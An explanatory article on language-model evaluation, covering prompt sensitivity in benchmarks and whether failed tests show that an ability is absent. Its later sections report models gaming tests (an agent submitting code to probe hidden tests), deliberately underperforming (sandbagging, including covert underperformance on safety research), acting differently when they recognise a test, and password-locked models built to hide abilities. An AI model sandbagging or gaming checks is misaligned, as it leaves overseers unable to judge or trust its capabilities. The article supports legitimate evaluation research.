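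Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and several open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
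|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model, and paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. Written reasoning barely helped Claude Opus 4.5 with the worst word-level changes, reducing its average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4.

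The same results imply that the best variant beat the original wording by at most about 3 points, a gain that came from paraphrases with Llama 3.1 8B. In most cases the gain was a point or less. The benchmarks' own wording was therefore already close to the best of the equivalent wordings, and searching through paraphrases would have raised scores only slightly.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though this figure includes swaps between nearly equal models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts, and some models moved by up to seven places on the overall score. Yet the typical model's score varied by only 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Most of the movement was in the crowded middle of the table, and the groups at the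 top and bottom stayed separate.

### Five prompts on an established leaderboard

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured the gap itself. The Stanford team started from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a testing framework with public leaderboards. Their default was a commonly reported HELM set-up, with an instruction but no solved examples and no request for reasoning. They compared it with four alternatives:

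- the same instruction in the template of the DSPy library
- that template with a request for step-by-step reasoning
- a reasoning prompt with examples chosen by random search
- a reasoning prompt with instructions and examples chosen by MIPROv2

The team tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. The table gives each model's average across the seven benchmarks.

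| Model | Default | Reformatted | With reasoning | Random search | MIPROv2 | Best minus default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 7.0 |
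| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

The best prompt beat the default by about 6 points on average. Aali and colleagues picked the best prompt for each model by its test score, which favors prompts that scored well by chance. This can't explain much of the gain, because the single reasoning prompt added 5.7 points without any such selection.

Nearly all of the gain over the default prompt came from asking the models to reason. Across the six models, the average score was 60.5 with the default prompt, 61.4 after reformatting, 66.2 with a request for reasoning and 66.3 with the optimizers. A closer comparison on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, supports this. The team ran the optimized prompts with and without the request for reasoning and kept the instructions and examples the same. Averaged over these and the unoptimized prompts, Qwen3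 4B scored 8.7% without the request and 21.7% with it, and GPT-4o scored 19.9% without it and 26.8% with it.

The optimizers helped more on a test of following exact instructions, where Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the reformatted prompt, 75.3% with reasoning and 78.8% with MIPROv2. But on MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%.

The gap was smallest for o3 Mini, at 2.3 points. It was the only model in the group trained to reason at length. Its average was highest with the reformatted prompt, and asking it to reason step by step lowered the average slightly. After reformatting, its scores rose by 9 points on GPQA and 5 on GSM8K but hardly changed on the other five benchmarks. So even this small gap probably reflects how the model presented its answers, or how the software read them, more than how well it reasoned.

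Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained the most. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 44.9% with the default prompt to 66.2% with the reasoning prompt and 68.6% with the optimizers. That last score put it level with Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size that led it by 20 points with the default prompt.

According to Aali and colleagues, rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, and the model in first place changed on two. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points under the default prompt, but Claude led by 2.2 when each model used its best prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini went from leading by 13 points to trailing by 0.6. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so neither new leader is certain, but the loss of o3 Mini's 13-point lead is too large for that error to explain.

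The overall ranking of the six models, however, is the same in every column of the table, from the default prompt to MIPROv2. The gap between first and last place shrank from 23 points under the default prompt to 13 points under the best ones. The default prompt was therefore enough to identify the best model overall, but it would have badly misled a reader deciding whether the small model was good enough.

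### Kendall's tau and the tuned rankings

Sadjoli and colleagues, who tuned prompts separately for five unnamed models, report much larger changes in ranking. They summarize them with Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (number of pairs)

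Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average. Five models form ten pairs. On GSM8K, five of these pairs kept their order after the instructions were tuned, four reversed, and one had been tied beforehand. The formula gives (5 − 4)/10 = 0.10. The usual correction for ties replaces the 10 with √(10 × 9), which raises the result to 0.105.

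| Dataset | Test items | Tau between default and tuned rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 |
| Turning requests into database queries | 56 | 0.00 |
| Sorting requests to a digital assistant | 158 | 0.95 |
| Answering from help documents | 61 | 0.53 |
| Answering as a product consultant | 74 | −0.40 |
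| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |

The mean tau is 0.23, and Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that tuning greatly affects rankings. But tau is unstable with only five models. Each reversed pair lowers it by 0.2, so three reversals take it from 1 to 0.4. For two unrelated rankings of five models, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.41, so most of the values in the table could occur by chance. With 15 models there are 105 pairs, and reversing one changes tau by only 0.02.

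A low tau can also mean that the models were nearly equal before tuning. On GSM8K, the five default scores lay between 80.7% and 85.0%. Each had a standard error of about 2 points, so a different set of 300 questions might have ranked the models differently even with the same prompt. On the assistant-routing task, which had the highest tau, the default scores spanned 9.5 points and tuning moved no model by more than 2 points.

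Some individual gains were far too large to be noise, but several seem to come from fixing the format of the answers. On the delivery notes, Model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In the team's example, the model had filled fields with empty values under the default prompt. On OpenbookQA, where the grader searched for the word "Answer:" followed by a letter, Model A rose from 66.4% to 96.8%. It scored 97.4% with the original instructions and some randomly chosen solved examples, so it evidently knew most of the science already.

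The same doubt applies to the most striking change of ranking, in which Model D, with 8 billion parameters, took first place on GSM8K. Its score rose from 81.3% to 93.0%. The grader took the last whole number in a reply as the answer. In one case Model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left but ended its reply with "after 10 years", so the grader read its answer as 10. The tuned prompt told the model to put the final answer prominently at the end. Randomly chosen examples alone had raised the score to 92.0%, which suggests that the model could already do the maths.

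Better formatting is a real gain for a company that must feed a model's output into other software. It is weaker evidence about what the model knows, because a better grader would have detected much of the same ability under the default prompt.

Tuning lowered some scores too. On the consultant task, Model C fell from 68.2% to 64.9% and lost first place. The losses were larger when the search also chose examples. Compared with random examples, the chosen ones lowered Model C's score from 92.7% to 82.3% on GSM8K and Model A's from 97.4% to 85.4% on OpenbookQA. Each search was run only once, so it is hard to tell whether examples of that kind really lower these models' scores or whether the search picked bad ones by chance.

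### Models released in 2026

The best test on recent models is *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026). Every model started with the same instruction, to solve a chess puzzle by finding the single best move, and received the position and a list of legal moves. Six optimizers then tuned the prompt on 559 puzzles, and the team scored the results on another 559, with three runs of each.

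| Model | Tokens written per move | Default prompt | Best of six optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Jev 1.13 | picks from the list | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9% | 32.7% |

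The gains were statistically significant for four models: Jev, Qwen3.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Only Flash Lite gained more than about 2 points. Four of the six optimizers raised its score by at least 6 points, so its improvement isn't just the result of picking the best optimizer. It overtook GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, but a lead of 1 or 2 points on 559 puzzles could easily reverse on a new set.

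Neither of the two models that wrote long replies improved significantly. No optimizer found a better prompt for GPT-5.6 Luna, and one optimizer that added solved examples cut its score to 23.2%. This fits the idea that models that already reason have less to gain. But GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered immediately and also gained almost nothing, so models that don't reason don't always benefit from tuning. None of the prompts simply asked for written reasoning, the change that mattered most on HELM.

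Changing the model made far more difference than tuning the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55% of the puzzles with the default instruction, writing about 940 tokens per move. The team also used this model to draft the new prompts.

Evidence from other tasks is thinner. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), GPT-5.5's score rose after prompt optimization from 52% to 57% on one set of code reviews and from 61% to 67% on another. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 18% on the first set and went from 37% to 45% on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve on either. These changes are all within the variation between repeated runs, but the sets had only 40 and 49 cases, so the test could have missed a gain of 5 or even 10 points.

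In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven open models with the same three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for reasoning, and one that also contained solved examples. On a weighted average of four benchmarks, switching prompts reversed the order of one or two of the 21 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.90). The highest score under any prompt was 77.6%, by Gemma 4 26B with the plain prompt. It scored 72.4% when the prompt asked for reasoning and 69.9% when the prompt also contained examples.

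That result seems to favor default prompts, but the same study also shows how a test's set-up can understate a model's capability. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1% and 4% on GSM8K because the grading script found no final answer in at least 96% of cases. The model reasoned at length, and the set-up allowed only 512 tokens. When Manik and Wang searched the whole response for a likely answer, they estimated its accuracy at about 45% to 51%.

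The other warning concerns prompts meant to elicit reasoning that leave no room for it. On multiple-choice questions, the original reasoning prompts still instructed the models to reply with only the answer. In a follow-up on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the team let four of the models write up to four short steps and give the answer on a separate last line. Average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. With a different extraction script, it rose from 72.9% to 92.0%, so better extraction explains some of the improvement, and the room to reason probably explains much of the rest. A poor default prompt can evidently still greatly understate ability, even in models trained to reason.

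### What a shared prompt is good for

HELM deliberately uses simple, generic prompts. The aim, as quoted by Aali and colleagues, was to steer development towards models that don't need "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that does well only with specially chosen wording has a defect, which a shared prompt exposes.

A shared prompt also makes cheating harder. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows the risk for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. On a leaderboard where developers could supply their own prompts, one model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompt and the others kept their defaults. When the others used their worst prompts, any of the six models could come first. Tuning prompts adds noise even when developers do it honestly. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found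 that the ranking of prompts still changed between random samples of 200 questions.

These are good reasons to use a shared prompt for public comparisons and for following progress over time. They don't justify a prompt that prevents reasoning, since an evaluator can share a reasoning prompt just as easily. Cost doesn't justify one either. The reasoning prompt in the HELM study added 164 tokens to each question, compared with more than 1,700 for the optimized prompts, although the written reasoning also adds to the cost. The most expensive search for an optimized prompt cost under $10.

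A shared prompt can favor some models over others, as the scores of Phi-4-Reasoning show. The comparison is even less fair when the prompt was tuned on one of the models being compared. The chess prompt that worked best for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than handwritten reasoning prompts. A more robust method is to run several shared prompts, none of them tuned on a model in the comparison, and report all the scores, as Aali and colleagues recommend for public leaderboards. If a model leads under every prompt, its lead doesn't depend on which of those prompts is used.

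Default prompts can also be defended because most people never tune their prompts, so a plain prompt resembles ordinary use. This is right for someone who wants to know how well a chatbot will do for its users, as long as the test resembles what they do. Many default prompts don't resemble ordinary use. People rarely forbid a chatbot to explain itself, and they make typing mistakes that benchmark questions don't contain. A default score can therefore be too low for ordinary use because the prompt rules out reasoning, or too high because the questions have no typos. The defense fails for a company that will tune its prompts and for anyone worried about a determined attacker.

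Defenders of default prompts can also object that a prompt without reasoning is a weak baseline. This is a fair criticism of any claim that automatic prompt search uncovers large hidden abilities, since in the HELM study optimizing the prompt added almost nothing on average once the models were reasoning. But GEPA did produce gains on tasks such as HotpotQA, where the prompt can explain what to search for. The objection also doesn't justify using the weak prompt on leaderboards, where it made scores too low by about 6 points on average, and by more than 20 for one model on one benchmark.

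The last defense of default prompts is that the problem is going away because new models reason without being asked. The evidence mostly supports this for questions with short, checkable answers. The gap was about 2 points for o3 Mini, and neither of the chess models that reasoned at length gained significantly. Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, with reasoning effort set to high, also showed no clear effect of the prompt. For such tests, a plain prompt is probably adequate if the reasoning mode is on, the token limit is generous and the grader can find the answer. The defense is much weaker for agents, whose scores also depend on their tools and the program around them.

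## When a failed test shows that an ability is absent

A model that does well on a fair test can evidently do the task. If it does badly, either it can't do the task or something about the test kept it from succeeding. The difference may matter little for a public ranking, but it matters a great deal when a developer wants to release a model on the grounds that the model failed a test of a dangerous ability.

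### What one success proves and many failures don't

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if there is a reasonable prompt under which it exhibits that ability, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

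If t is the pass mark, then model M

- possesses the ability if S(M, P) ≥ t for at least one reasonable prompt P
- lacks it if S(M, P) < t for every reasonable prompt P

One successful prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, but failed prompts can't show that it lacks one, because there are always prompts that nobody has tried.

Gwern made this point about GPT-3 in 2020, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Critics were publishing questions that the model got wrong, and Gwern argued that the prompts caused many of these failures. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 at first scored no better than guessing, but it scored above 70% with better prompts. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected failures by questioning the model through a text-adventure game. When Douglas Summers-Stay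 put the same questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

Passing a test is evidence of an ability only if the conditions are fair. A model that guesses among four options will get about a quarter of the questions right, and an agent may find a way around the task. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. Some of the model's interim submissions contained code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. The final score depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Passing in this way shows that a model can exploit a test, but not whether it could have done the task legitimately.

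### How much a failure should count

Failed tests are still evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that each new kind of prompt has a 30% chance of bringing the ability out if the model has it. If the prompts work or fail independently, a model with the ability fails on all five prompts 0.7⁵ ≈ 16.8% of the time, while a model without it always fails. After five failures, the probability that the model has the ability drops from 50% to 0.168 / (1 + 0.168) ≈ 14%. After twenty, it is below 0.1%.

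The result changes if all the prompts can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model would fail whatever the prompt, perhaps because it is underperforming on purpose. Five failures then leave a 20% probability that the model has the ability. No number of failed prompts can take this below 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 9%, so the evaluator needs a different kind of evidence to get any lower.

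Inferring that a model lacks an ability therefore takes three premises:

- The search was wide, so that the prompts did not all share the same weakness.
- The model was not holding back.
- The evaluator's methods were at least as strong as those of the people who will use the model later.

The last premise is hardest to defend for a model whose weights are public, because both training methods and scaffolds keep improving after release.

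Google DeepMind makes an inference of this kind in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. Its researchers test whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and whether it can get around oversight. They consider both abilities necessary for scheming, the deliberate and deceptive pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's. They argue that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully in deployment, and they apply this argument to the latest Gemini models at the time.

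The argument's weak point is its second premise, because a model that was good at stealth could fail the tests on purpose. But it would have to leave no signs of doing so, and less capable predecessors would probably have been worse at hiding it. If earlier models in the same series failed openly and their scores rose smoothly, the inference is safer than for one model tested alone.

### Reasons for a false failure

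A capable model can fail for several reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| Reason | Example | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood format | The grading script rarely found Phi-4-Reasoning's final answers | Read the replies and improve the grader |
| Refusal | Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, often declined to answer | Test a version trained not to refuse |
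| Ability tied to a context | Some older models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated | Vary the user, language and setting |
| Recognition of a test | GPT-5 refused more tasks when a label marked them as a test of dangerous skills | Compare results with and without signs of a test |
| Sandbagging | A model told that high scores will have bad consequences gives wrong answers | Train the model further on the task |

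The reasons can overlap. A model may recognize a test and then refuse or underperform. Recognizing a test can also change the results without any intent to deceive, for example if the model takes fewer shortcuts when it infers that someone will check its work. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and a model's developer can also arrange it. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from inspectors.

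### Recognizing a test

Test recognition affects capability scores only if models can tell a test from ordinary use and then perform differently. There is fairly strong evidence that they can tell. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes 2025 experiments by Needham and colleagues. The best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 at separating tests from real conversations, compared with 0.81 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap was smaller when the records showed agents at work.

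The ability to recognize tests has since spread. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost none of this ability to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The finding comes from the lab Neo Research. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

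An evaluator can't rely on a model to say when it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on 3,000 replies from each of six open models to prompts from an honesty test. For every model, at least 93.9% of the replies contained no sign that it had recognized a test. The models may have rarely recognized the test, or they may have rarely written about it, so a reply that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model thought the situation was real.

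What a model recognizes about a test can affect its actions without appearing in its answer. Igor Ivanov quotes a METR report on an experiment in which evaluators added false labels about the test's purpose to some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when the label described the task as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or described refusal as the desired behavior, but it rarely mentioned the label in its final output. In a real test of cyber skills, each such refusal would lower the score. The label resembles the source labels used in training, except that it changes whether the model attempts the task.

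Telling a model that it is being tested can also reduce cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if shortcuts raise a model's score, a line like this could lower the score without changing the underlying ability.

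*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. On tests of dangerous abilities, the worry is that a model underperforms to avoid scrutiny or retraining. The GPT-5 result is directly relevant to this worry, although refusing a task is easier to notice than quietly doing it badly. The Fable result concerns a tendency, and it affects capability scores only where cheating affects them.

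### Underperformance on demand

Several experiments have shown that models can underperform when a prompt gives them a reason to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes one in which researchers measured models' accuracy on MMLU, then asked the models to score at specific lower levels. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform. The skill at following instructions that usually helps evaluators bring out an ability also helps a model hide one when asked.

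According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), prompts designed to heighten models' awareness of being tested made them underperform more, but had much less effect on programming tasks. Models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they intended to fail, but then produced correct code.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used MMLU's four-option questions to test several ways of recovering abilities from models whose prompts gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. One method supplied the opening words of the reply, one added five solved examples, and one trained a small add-on to the model's weights on correct answers.

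| Model | MMLU accuracy when told to underperform | With opening words supplied | With five solved examples | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 42.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

Solved examples worked best for Qwen but made Mistral worse. An evaluator who tried only the two prompting methods on Llama would have seen scores no higher than 28%, close to guessing, although the model reached 74.5% after training. The training results are averages of five runs, which varied by about 11 points for both Qwen and Llama, so a single run could also be misleading.

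Llama's first score of 16.5% is far below chance. A model that knows nothing should get about 100 of 400 four-option questions right, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 9. A score of 16.5% would be 66 right answers, almost four standard deviations too few. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that scoring this far below chance takes knowledge, because a person must recognize the right answer in order to avoid it. Psychologists use this principle to detect people who fake an impairment.

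But the check misses many cases. Mistral and Qwen scored about 25% in the same experiment, as a model that knew nothing would. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A very low score can also come from replies with no usable answer, so an evaluator has to rule that out before suspecting sandbagging.

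In all these experiments, someone gave the model a reason to fail, but at least one report now describes a model underperforming without being told to. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays findings that OpenAI's model did worse than it could have on AI safety research. If the findings hold up, evaluators can no longer assume that a leading model is performing as well as it can.

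Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, judged in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that the models of the time were not yet capable of sandbagging on carefully chosen tasks. The essay also argues that if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its scores there will look odd next to its scores on similar tasks. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the habit, because the developer is constantly trying to raise those scores. Evaluators can spot odd scores only when they know roughly what to expect, which they often don't for unfamiliar abilities.

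### Models trained to hide an ability

To find out which methods recover a hidden ability, researchers need models known to have one. Redwood Research proposed building such models in an earlier post, *Password-locked models*, and Greenblatt and colleagues carried out the main study in 2024.

Researchers trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate Pythia-1B's poor programming answers unless the prompt contained the password. They did the same for competition maths, explanations of errors in code, and MMLU questions. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, and averaged the results over three runs.

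On the tasks with long answers, further training on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because one answer letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole solution.

Training on one area of maths also restored performance in the others. When the team hid both programming and maths ability in the same model, training on one brought back much of the other, and this sometimes worked even when different areas had different passwords. An evaluator may therefore not need demonstrations of the exact task. However, training on a subject in which the team had never hidden the ability was much less effective at restoring the hidden ones.

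When the team trained the locked models on poor demonstrations from Llama 7B, the models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below what they could do with the password. More demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a conclusion from Anthropic's testing of Claude 3, which included training on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If the new model can do better than its demonstrations, such training may teach it to perform below its ability.

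If no demonstrations exist but a grader can recognize a right answer, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which makes successful answers more likely. In the 2024 experiments, this recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations, provided that the initial weak answers were good enough. It did less well on maths, where the model imitating Pythia-1B almost never reached a correct answer. Models locked into producing random tokens didn't improve, because they never produced a correct answer to reinforce.

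In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by building "circuit-broken" models as well as ordinary password-locked ones. Circuit-broken models are trained so that their internal activity is disrupted when the password is missing. The researchers compared prompting, further training and steering (changing a model's internal activity directly while it runs) on programming problems and on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

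On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On the programming problems, only further training recovered it in the circuit-broken models. A likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer requires only one correct token, while a program requires the model to keep writing correctly for hundreds of tokens. Hofstätter and colleagues also found that combinations of methods tended to work better than single ones, and they recommend further training when evaluators have the necessary access.

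The circuit-broken models could write working programs, but none of the prompts the team tried revealed this ability. This is the clearest case against inferring from failed prompts that a model lacks an ability.

Niyigaba and colleagues returned to these two kinds of model in November 2026, using versions of Mistral and multiple-choice questions. Their own method adjusts a few attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. They select the heads by how much each head's connections change when the model underperforms.

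| Accuracy without the password | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, instruction-following | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words supplied | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Training a small add-on | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
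| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Prompting beat ordinary further training on both password-locked models, by as much as 30 points. The amount of training may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier advice. Niyigaba and colleagues mention runs with four and sixteen demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. A failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore no more conclusive than a failed prompt unless the training was thorough.

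The last column is the most worrying for evaluators, because prompts alone left this model close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best method reached only 39.2%. Hofstätter and colleagues had more success with prompts on the same kinds of question, possibly because they also combined techniques.

### How little training brings an ability out

If a model fails a test, receives further training and then passes, the training may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can start with identical scores and both end in improvement. They differ in how much the model has to learn.

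Donoway and others had measured this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) by limiting how many of a model's parameters could change. They expressed the result as the share of the gap recovered:

share = (score after limited training − score before) / (score after full training − score before)

If full training raises a model's score from 30% to 80%, limited training that raises it to 55% recovers half of the gap. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 100 is one in 70 million. A change that small can hardly contain a new skill, so most of the ability it brings out must already have been in the model.

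The 2026 paper measures the information learned from the training data instead. During training, the model predicts each answer before it learns from it. Its loss on that answer is the number of bits needed to correct the prediction, which is small when the model gave the right answer a high probability. The excess description length adds up how much worse each prediction was than those of the finished model:

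EDL = Σ [loss on answer i before learning from it − average loss of the finished model on new questions]

Suppose two invented models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer, the same as guessing among four options, and finish at 0.2. One drops to 0.2 after a single example, so its EDL is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its loss averages 0.9 bits above the final value and its EDL is about 900 bits. Before training, no one could have distinguished them by their test scores. The first model almost certainly had the ability already, and the second probably learned it.

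*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper on the same measure, reports that pattern in real models across arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. However, a model may also have to learn the answer format, which produces a quick early improvement of its own. Evaluators should fix the format first, or they may mistake a model that has only learned where to put its answer for one with a hidden skill.

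These methods can provide positive evidence that an ability is absent, which prompting can't. A model probably lacked the ability if it needs thousands of good examples before it improves at all, while similar models with the ability need only a few. The conclusion is still a matter of degree, because many tasks require both skills that the model has and skills that it doesn't.

In November, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to natural cases in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, though they studied tendencies rather than abilities. Their method trains 3% to 25% of the parameters in a small add-on and measures how far the model adopts a behavior, compared with training the whole add-on. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend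 hard drugs.

Kane and colleagues' ordinary test prompts detected none of the three behaviors. They then trained the model on examples of each. With 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of the full effect for false claims about running code and 0% for the other two. Similarly, Gemma 3 27B, which is known to express distress in long conversations, picked up this behavior more readily than two models that don't show it.

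The method worked only when the number of trained parameters was within a certain range. The model learned nothing when too few were trained and learned every behavior equally well when too many were. Kane and colleagues chose cases in which they already knew the answer, and they did not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behavior. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model would also have to know which behavior to look for.

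### From planted abilities to natural ones

The experiments with planted abilities prove that a model can have a skill that prompts fail to elicit. One example is enough to prove this, and the circuit-broken models provide it. The experiments give much weaker support to the claim that training will always reveal a skill the model acquired naturally, because no number of recovered skills can prove it.

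Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons for caution. A password is a simple rule, whereas a natural ability may depend on context in complicated ways. Natural models may also never happen to produce a good answer, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to strengthen. Finally, the team had first trained its strong models to do well on the task, so the hidden skill may have been unusually easy to elicit.

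They tested part of this worry with small models of 18 million parameters that learned simple sequences of number operations. Some models had the password lock from the start of training, and others had it added afterwards. Those locked from the start could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data. The result is reassuring about the timing of the lock, though these small models, trained on an artificial task, are very different from commercial ones.

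Redwood Research also gives a general reason to expect training to work, whatever the mechanism behind the failure. If a model fails because of one line of thought, such as "I should do badly here to look safe", training can improve the score simply by removing that thought. Learning not to hold back should be easy and take few examples, much like learning not to refuse. Small amounts of training worked in the experiments, which fits this argument.

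The argument weakens as models become more capable than the people who test them. If a human can't demonstrate the best answer, training on human answers may hide part of the ability, as the Llama 7B demonstrations did. Models may also do best with methods that people wouldn't use. For example, Redwood Research mentions AI agents that checked their score on a set of research tasks about eight times as often as human experts did. A model might also deliberately hide a skill during reinforcement learning by avoiding its best approach, so that the approach never earns a reward.

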